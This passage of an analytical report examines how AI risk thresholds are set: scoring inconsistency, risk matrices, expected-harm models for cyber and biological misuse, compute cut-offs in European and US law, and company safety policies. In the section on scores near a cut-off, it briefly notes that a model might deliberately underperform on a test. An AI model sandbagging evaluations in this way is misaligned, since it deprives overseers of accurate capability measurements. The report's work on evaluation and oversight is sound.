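Mell and colleagues gave the experts the answers to the eight questions, but in practice analysts have to work them out themselves. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). For a common flaw called stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page, 58% said that a user has to do something for the attack to work. About 60% said that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, and the rest said that it spreads.

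These two answers matter a great deal. If such a flaw needs no privileges and causes some loss of confidentiality and integrity, the formula gives these scores:

| | Damage stays within the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A user has to act | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user has to act | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The range is 1.8 points, more than four times the largest error that Mell and colleagues found in the formula. It includes 7.0, the boundary between "medium" and "high".

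Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the raters had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Years of experience with the system made no difference to how well participants scored, but those who consulted the documentation while rating did better.

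Some raters also work backwards from the result they want. One participant reported choosing "physical access" arbitrarily to force a low score, because the honest answers gave a score that seemed too high. Most participants still found the system useful, partly because it gives them a common language for severity. AI severity scales are likely to be less consistent, since their raters have to judge disasters that have never happened. Their builders should have some cases rated twice and publish how often the level changes.

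### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines severity levels with likelihood levels. Each cell has a rating, which assessors use to decide which risks to deal with first. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox proved that such tables have limits that no choice of ratings can remove.

Cox required only that every risk with the top rating have a higher expected harm (probability times severity) than every risk with the bottom rating. He showed that a top-rated cell then cannot share an edge with a bottom-rated one. Suppose the two cells cover the same range of probabilities and meet at a severity boundary. A risk just below the boundary with the highest probability in the range has a higher expected harm than a risk just above it with the lowest probability, but the first risk gets the bottom rating, which breaks the requirement.

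He then added the conditions that a small increase in a risk should not move it straight from the bottom rating to the top, and that cells covering similar amounts of expected harm should have the same rating. If both axes start at zero, every cell in the lowest row and column must have the bottom rating, and no cell in the next row and column can have the top one. In a five-by-five matrix, only nine of the 25 cells can therefore have the top rating.

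The argument about edges applies to any two neighbouring cells with different ratings, so reversals are possible throughout a matrix. Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix has ratings from 0 to 9. For probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the rating is 5 at severity level 3 and 6 at level 4. The boundary between those two levels is 40,000 deaths.

| | Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Rating |
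|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 39,000 | 1 in 110 | About 355 | 5 |
| Risk B | 41,000 | 1 in 900 | About 46 | 6 |

Risk A has nearly eight times the expected deaths of risk B but a lower rating. Giving extra weight to the worst disasters would not justify this, because risk B's 41,000 deaths are hardly worse than risk A's 39,000, and no reasonable extra weight would make up for a probability eight times lower.

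Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because precise probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. This is a fair reason to let assessors answer in ranges. Wisakanto and colleagues also summarise a set of scenarios by its highest rating instead of its average, which requires only that the ratings be ordered. But the matrix discards information when an assessor has a more precise estimate. At level 5, one cell covers a 144-fold range of deaths and a tenfold range of probabilities, so two risks in it can differ up to 1,440-fold in expected deaths. Assessors can avoid this loss by reporting their ranges for deaths and probability next to the rating and comparing those ranges directly when two risks have similar ratings.

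## Converting capability into expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has test scores, but a rule about harm is written in terms of deaths or dollars. One proposed way to convert scores into harm is to estimate expected harm, by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the amount of harm it would cause and adding the results.

Most AI companies' safety policies base the company's duties on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies also set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a company might promise that its model will add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than limits on capability, but think risk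 estimates are still too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate expected harm. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into quantities that experts can estimate, and estimate the harm without AI. Then they pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how AI at each level would change the quantities, and combine the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share.

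### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into pathways, such as one type of attack by one type of attacker. For each pathway,

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

One way to estimate the harm AI adds is to subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with AI for each pathway, then add up the differences. If every successful attack in a hypothetical pathway costs $5 million, the difference for that pathway is $5 million times the increase in the expected number of successful attacks.

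| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $100 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 3% | $225 million |
| Added by AI | | | $125 million |

Of the $125 million, $50 million comes from 500 extra attempts at the old success rate, $50 million from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts, and $25 million from the higher success rate on the extra attempts. An analyst who assumed that only the new attackers use AI would count 500 attempts at a 3% success rate and get $75 million.

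All three quantities have a true zero, so multiplying them is meaningful, but multiplying their averages gives the correct expected harm only if the quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose analysts think the AI model is equally likely to be weak, with 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate, or strong, with 2,000 attempts at 4%. The averages are still 1,500 attempts and 3%, which would give 45 successes. But the weak model would lead to 20 successes and the strong one to 80, so the expected number is 50, and the expected added harm is $150 million instead of $125 million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

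Harm also depends on who can use the AI model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for a public API (internet access to a model the company hosts) and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The invented AI model would therefore add $250 million in harm a year if its developer released the weights. The multiplier has to apply only to the added harm, because restricting access to a model does not stop the crimes that people were committing without it.

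### Annual totals and single incidents

A threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident would not cover the attacks in this example, which cost $5 million each, even if AI made them so frequent that they cost $10 billion a year in total.

An AI model that created a one-in-eight chance each year of a $1 billion disaster would also add $125 million in expected annual harm. A single-incident rule is meant for this kind of model, even though the model would cause no damage in seven years out of eight. Both models have the same expected annual harm, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently needs more information than that figure.

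Anterola and colleagues compare their annual totals with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, which applies to single incidents. They acknowledge the mismatch and describe the figure as an order-of-magnitude reference. Most of their total comes from many small crimes, so a total above $1 billion a year does not mean that a model meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

They also credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the "natural currency" for misuse thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues allow a risk threshold to be either a single expected value or several pairs of likelihood and severity. They report that regulators more often use several pairs when limiting deaths. Engineers plot such limits as a curve showing how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen. Such a curve could allow frequent $5 million losses while forbidding a one-in-eight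 chance of losing $1 billion.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The choice of scale matters most when analysts turn a benchmark score into a probability of success. Trials that compare people's performance with and without AI would be better evidence, but Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks because such trials are expensive and go out of date with each new model.

They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve, and to estimate how likely attackers with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step. "Can solve" here means that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on this task and easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. Real models don't fit this pattern as neatly. GPT-5, for example, had uneven results on METR tasks of similar length.

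The experts' answers require only that the tasks be ranked by difficulty, since each question names a particular task. To get a probability for a model that falls between two tasks, analysts have to join the answers with a curve, which means assuming how far apart the tasks are. Suppose experts agree that a score of 20% on some benchmark means a 2% chance of a successful attack, and a score of 60% means an 18% chance. A straight line and a logistic curve can both pass through these two points. The table assumes 1,000 attempts a year at $5 million per success, and the same $100 million baseline as before.

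| Benchmark score | Chance of success, straight line | Chance of success, logistic curve | Added annual harm, straight line | Added annual harm, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2% | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | 10% | 6.3% | $400 million | $214 million |
| 60% | 18% | 18% | $800 million | $800 million |
| 80% | 26% | 42% | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

If a regulator allows $300 million of added harm a year, the benchmark cut-off is 35% with the straight line and about 44% with the logistic curve. Two developers could accept the same limit and the same expert answers, and still disagree about whether a model that scores 40% is safe to release. Asking the experts about more tasks would reduce the disagreement at scores between the known points, but not beyond the hardest task on the benchmark, where the next generation of models may well be.

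### How far experts can supply the mapping

Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi study with a group discussion between rounds. To reduce overconfidence, they ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Analysts turn the revised answers into probability distributions and draw many random samples from them (Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a range of possible annual harm instead of one number.

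The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine types of cyberattack. According to Anterola and colleagues, a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine. Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk.

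There is little evidence that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates for attacks without AI. They had falsified three of the estimates and the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and noticing a planted error is easier than estimating how a future AI model will change the success rate of attacks.

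A stronger test would compare past forecasts with the harm that followed. Jackson and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Estimates of the damage attacks cause vary widely between sources, and incident reports often don't record whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks without it, so they may eventually be able to measure this baseline only in experiments.

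### The cyber calibration

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with figures from surveys of British businesses and American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. They treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound because many victims don't report their losses. The $500 billion estimate also includes spending on defence, which isn't a loss from any particular attack.

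They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure, and assume that AI increases the number of attempts on each by between 2% and 20%. For two pathways, they take the probability of success from a test in which AI models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, so they set its probability of success against real companies at 60%.

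This mapping assumes that real companies are exactly as hard to attack as the simulated one. Anterola and colleagues also multiply probability estimates for the attack's stages, most of them taken from Barrett and colleagues' work on ransomware, and get an 8.4% chance of completing the whole attack. They use the 60% and report the sevenfold difference as an open question. The test result also depends on the computing budget, because models get further in the attack when they are allowed to process more text.

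With these assumptions, a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm if anyone can use it through a public API. Most of this does not depend on the test. A model that completed the attack in 2 runs out of 10 would add $55.9 billion, and one that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. About 73% of the total comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, for which Anterola and colleagues chose the size of AI's effect themselves.

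| Release condition | Added harm with a $100 billion baseline | With a $500 billion baseline | With a $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| API for vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
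| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures rest on little evidence. They describe the parameters as illustrative, since they chose the ten pathways' values to add up to $500 billion and set the release multipliers without a source. They also omit the Monte Carlo step, so the figures have no proper uncertainty ranges. They firmly defend only one result, that public release adds more than $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines.

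That result is robust mainly because an AI model only has to increase the $500 billion baseline by more than 0.2% to add more than $1 billion of harm. Even a baseline of $16.6 billion would give about $2.3 billion of added harm. The result for vetted users is much less robust, because multipliers a little over three times as large would push it above $1 billion.

The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which could greatly reduce the harm from common crimes. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers used AI too and reached the same rates on the six most common pathways, the total would rise to about $164 billion.

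The cyber threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues applies once a model completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, under a fixed computing budget and a number of runs set in advance. It is not based on any of these dollar figures. It needs only an order and a reference task, so it does not require choosing a curve. To keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. This safeguard does not work as intended, because with the method they name, any single success puts the lower end above zero. A regulator who wants protection from luck would have to require more successes or require the lower end to exceed some value higher than zero.

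### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not assign values to its terms. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers cannot observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these quantities but cannot check their estimates against past attacks.

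Benchmark scores are a poor guide to expected harm because they cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts score about 22%. But a study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the language models of the time. Anthropic has tested how much its models help with more of the process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

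Large gains on part of a process can have little effect on the whole. Suppose an attack has three necessary stages with success probabilities of 50%, 5% and 5%, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 800. An AI model that makes the first stage certain only raises this to 1 in 400. If it doubles the chance of success at every stage, the overall chance rises eightfold to 1 in 100. Alternative routes through a stage also raise the chance of success. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works, so a risk model that includes only one will underestimate the danger.

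Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support a numerical threshold, but they describe what one might look like. It would apply if experts' estimates implied that AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a set factor, such as two, with most of the increase at the hardest stages. How much expected harm this adds depends on the initial chance of success. For equally harmful attacks, doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds 10,000 times as much expected harm as doubling a one-in-a-million chance, yet both could meet the threshold. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

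### The case for and against expected harm

Expected harm is attractive mainly because one unit can cover many risks and developers. Without a common unit, a company can't compare its limits across risks, so it may set a strict limit on cyber capabilities and a lax one on biological capabilities without noticing. Expected harm also makes likelihood part of the decision, whereas capability thresholds often rest on the mere possibility of disaster. And it lets developers choose whichever safeguards reduce the harm most cheaply.

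These comparisons are fair only if all developers make their estimates the same way. A developer with a financial interest in releasing its model can lower its harm estimate by choosing a low success rate or a generous multiplier for its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors estimate each step without seeing the overall result. Regulators must also define the baseline. If each company counts only the harm beyond what its competitors' models already make possible, every company may report almost no added harm even though the industry as a whole adds a great deal.

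Rare catastrophes can also account for most of the expected harm. In the invented case, suppose the AI model also created a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. This would add $1 billion to expected annual harm, eight times as much as all the ordinary attacks. If experts can say only that the chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the addition is anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, and estimating the harm from ordinary attacks more carefully does little to narrow the total. Raman and colleagues similarly say that estimates for novel disasters tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

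A precise total can hide this uncertainty. If analysts know the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success each only to within a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision. Murray and colleagues would keep the numbers but report a distribution, for instance as the probability that annual damage exceeds a stated amount. A distribution is more useful to a regulator than an average because it also shows the chance of a very bad year.

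Some people also object that expected harm counts one $1 billion disaster as no worse than 200 attacks that cost $5 million each, although the disaster might bankrupt insurers or overwhelm emergency services. A regulator could give large incidents extra weight, for example by raising each loss to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by its probability. The one-in-eight chance of a $1 billion disaster would then count for nearly three times as much as the $125 million of added small attacks. But nothing in the data supports 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.5, so the regulator would have to defend the choice as a judgement about how much worse large disasters are.

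Regulators who measure harm in a common unit must still decide how much of it to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. For accidents of the same size, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion per year. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times as strict, although both are expressed in deaths and yearly probabilities.

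## Setting the cut-off in laws and company rules

Estimates of expected harm had little influence on the AI cut-offs now in use. European legislators wanted a number that would identify the most advanced models, California's legislators changed a casualty figure between drafts, and AI companies mostly described dangerous abilities in words.

### Europe's 10^25 operations

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so legislators needed a number to separate the leading models from the rest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests that legislators probably chose 10^25 training operations for this purpose. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies were developing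 such models, and the Commission put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros. The small number of developers and the high cost are good reasons to expect few models above the threshold, but they are not evidence that a model becomes dangerous at that level.

The Commission has explained a lower cut-off in more detail. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate certain kinds of content, such as language. According to the Commission's July guidelines (European Commission, 2025), this figure draws on estimates for eight models with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The smallest model took more operations than the largest because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The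 cut-off therefore combines a survey of existing models with a judgement about how large a general-purpose model is.

The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the 10^25 figure was still in force in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. The Commission can update the figure and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. Under Recital 111, any such measure should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and could take into account how many people the model may affect. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the systemic-risk class, using criteria that include its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools.

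### Which way the number should move

If algorithms improve threefold a year, what 10^25 operations bought in one year needs only a third as many operations the next year. Three years later it needs

10^25 / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^23.

A regulator who wants to keep covering models of the same capability should therefore lower the cut-off to that figure. One who wants to cover only the leading models should instead raise it, because the largest training runs are growing. Erben and colleagues report four- to fivefold annual growth between 2018 and 2024. Three more years at that rate would take the cut-off to between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27, at least 1,700 times the lowered cut-off.

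They recommend raising the cut-off to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. A regulator's limited staff is a legitimate reason to raise a cut-off, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the excluded models are. An older model does not become safer because a newer one exists, although society may have learned to cope with it.

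### Counting operations

The Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate a model's training operations in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the time the chips ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many language models they can instead use

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed, 10,000 chips need about 23 days.

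Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Larger disagreements arise over what belongs in the total.

| Computation | Counted towards Europe's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
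| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Training a large model that then teaches a smaller one (distillation) | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

The distillation rule allows a small model to acquire some of a large model's abilities while staying below the cut-off. Leaving out computation after release matters more for reasoning models, which can improve their answers by computing for longer. Two models with the same total training computation can therefore differ in what they can do for a user with a lot of computing power.

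How to account for numerical precision is also disputed. Chips can usually perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, often about twice as many when the length is halved. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers could have to report up to twice as many operations for the same time on the same chips, without necessarily getting a better model.

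Even a perfect count of training computation would predict capability only loosely. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally led to better text prediction. Computation also helps predict average results across many tasks, but it is unreliable for any single task, a serious weakness for a rule about one dangerous ability.

### The case for a rough proxy

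Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider training computation the best available way to decide which models deserve further scrutiny. Developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the high cost of cutting-edge training lets regulators target a narrow group. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer from an AI developer, accepts that outsiders can verify computation and that the figure is often available early in development.

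Before training, there is no model to test, so no capability test can replace a cut-off based on computation. Erben, Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will exceed the cut-off. This early notice is a strong reason to use computation to decide which models to examine. But because the cut-off will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, it would be a poor basis for banning every model above 10^25 operations.

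### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, and that a developer is "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify.

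The law's definition of catastrophe determines which risks these companies must plan for. An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. The final law lowered it to more than 50 but kept the $1 billion figure for damage, which doubled the implied dollars per casualty. The right number depends on what the legislature considers catastrophic, so counting deaths cannot show whether it is 50 or 100.

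An exact number at least settles most cases, provided people report it correctly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton both give the cut-off as 50 or more people. But SB 53 itself, officially the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets it at more than 50, so an incident with exactly 50 casualties and little property damage would not count.

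New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anterola and colleagues report that it uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. Laws with the same figures can still cover different harms, because a law must also define how closely the harm has to be connected to the developer. In the version of RAISE that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with SB 53 in 2025, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, which could include deaths that the developer's activities made somewhat more likely.

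### Company thresholds in words

Companies' cyber thresholds mostly describe abilities or outcomes. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording in force in July 2026.

| Company and level | What triggers the threshold | What the company must judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Which targets are reasonably well defended |
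| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | How many systems are "many", and what is novel |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | How much help is enough, and what scale is severe |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

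Anthropic's earlier policy said the right cyber threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, although the company still tests for cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the harm that results. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance because few attackers can access it. Thresholds worded this way don't imply a precision that no test supports. But two careful assessors with the same test results can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a company under commercial pressure can choose the more convenient interpretation.

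Some companies also give figures for severe harm. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under California's law but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

### How assessors scored the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment).

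Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored clearly higher than the rest. Meta named the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI gave a figure, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. None of the 12 companies combined the severity of harm with a probability. xAI, for example, didn't say whether it would accept a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-a-million chance of such an attack.

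Stelling and colleagues want companies to set explicit limits on acceptable risk because outsiders can then see when a company relaxes them. Without an explicit limit, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them. None had shown that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its stated limit.

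A company could reply that its probability estimates are too poor to publish. Koessler and colleagues share the concern, and it is a reasonable argument against basing release decisions on the estimates. It is a weaker reason not to state a limit, because a company can decide what chance of 100 deaths it would accept before it can measure that chance well.

A company earns points for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scores cover only written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its commitments that the researchers assessed. The scoring steps are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, with verbal descriptions such as "partially addressed". Because these are ordered categories, a one-point lead for Anthropic over OpenAI means very little, but this does not affect the finding that no company states a probability.

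### Methods from examination boards

Examination boards have long had to decide what score is good enough, for example to practise medicine. Under the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, a panel first describes a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The board adds up each judge's probabilities to get the candidate's expected score, then averages these scores across the judges to set the pass mark.

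For an AI rule, the borderline candidate would be the least capable model that should trigger the duty. Suppose a cyber test has five tasks, and one judge estimates this model's chances of passing them at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for an expected 2.9 successes. If two other judges expect 2.4 and 3.1, the average is 2.8 out of five, so the cut-off is 56%. The judges' disagreement gives this cut-off a standard error of about 4 percentage points before anyone tests a model.

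The bookmark method starts with questions sorted from easiest to hardest. Each judge marks the last question that the borderline candidate would have, say, at least a two-in-three chance of answering correctly. The board then uses an item response model to find the ability at which the chance on that question is exactly two in three. Under the Rasch model this is

θ = b + log 2 ≈ b + 0.69,

where *b* is the question's difficulty. If the board used a one-in-two chance instead, the same bookmark would give θ = b. Judges should move their bookmarks when the required chance changes, but if they don't move them far enough, a technical choice will change the pass mark.

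Murray and colleagues' method for cyber risk already resembles the bookmark method, since it asks experts about a model that can solve a named task but nothing harder. AI panels could also copy exam panels, where judges usually make their own estimates, discuss them, and then revise. Many exam boards also show judges how many candidates would pass, and an AI panel could similarly look at which existing models would trigger the duty.

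The main difficulty is that people judging AI models have much less relevant experience. Someone who examines medical students has probably met many borderline ones and can find out how those who passed went on to perform. Few people have seen what attackers do with a model that is only just dangerous. Models also have uneven abilities, so two judges may imagine very different borderline models, one good at finding security flaws and the other at planning attacks. The panel should therefore agree on a profile of the borderline model's abilities before estimating anything.

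The cut-off can also depend on who the judges are. Judges who work for a company have a reason to push a proposed cut-off higher if they know it would cover the company's next product. Raman and colleagues recommend that several groups of stakeholders deliberate on thresholds together, which would make it harder for one company to set the cut-off alone.

### When a score falls close to the line

Suppose the cut-off on a capability index is 150 and a model scores 148 with a standard error of 2. That standard error is realistic, close to what Epoch AI's published interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. The cut-off is one standard error above the score, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 16% chance that the model's true value is above 150.

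Whether to act on a 16% chance depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the probability *p*, and suppose that missing a model above the line costs ten times as much as imposing the duty on a model below it. Acting has the lower expected cost when

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

The regulator should therefore act on the model that scored 148. With a standard error of 2, the chance reaches 9% at a score of about 147.3, so the regulator can act on any model with that score or higher.

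| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the chance is above | Score for action |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 150.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 148.7 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 147.3 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 145.3 |

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the cut-off and the standard error exactly, and that before the test it had no reason to think some true values more likely than others. Dropping the last assumption can change the decision. Suppose similar models have true values that average 145, with a standard deviation of 3. Combining this with the test result gives a best estimate of 147.1 and a standard error of about 1.7. The chance that the model is above the cut-off falls to about 4%, so the regulator should no longer act.

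It also assumes that every miss is equally harmful. Missing a model at 160 is probably worse than missing one at 150.1, and a regulator who can estimate the harm at each level should use those estimates instead of a single ratio. The ten-to-one ratio is a value judgement, because it weighs harm to possible victims against the burden of an unnecessary duty on developers and users.

A standard error covers only some of the ways a test can go wrong. If evaluators use poor prompts, or a model deliberately underperforms, repeating the test will not reveal the problem. Repetition can also make a misleading result more likely if the developer chooses which score to report. A model with a true value of 151 has a 31% chance of scoring below 150 on one test. If its developer runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 67%.

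### Safety margins

Raman and colleagues recommend a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the cut-off to allow for such errors or for progress between tests. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 index points a year and it tests them every three months. The models could gain 3.5 points before the next test, so adding this to the 2.7-point margin for measurement error would lower the score that triggers action from 150 to about 144.

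Larger margins cause more false alarms, and people can easily add a safety margin twice. If a panel sets the cut-off at 150 because it suspects the danger begins at 155, and an evaluator then subtracts six points for safety, the rule takes effect at 144, which is 11 points below the suspected danger and may be lower than anyone intended. Rule-makers can prevent this by publishing the cut-off and the margin separately, with a reason for each.

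The European rule on computation includes no margin for error in its cut-off of 10^25 operations. The European Commission accepts estimates that a developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a training run reported as 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25. A regulator who wanted to catch every such case would ask developers to report any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24.

### Cut-offs that name a reference

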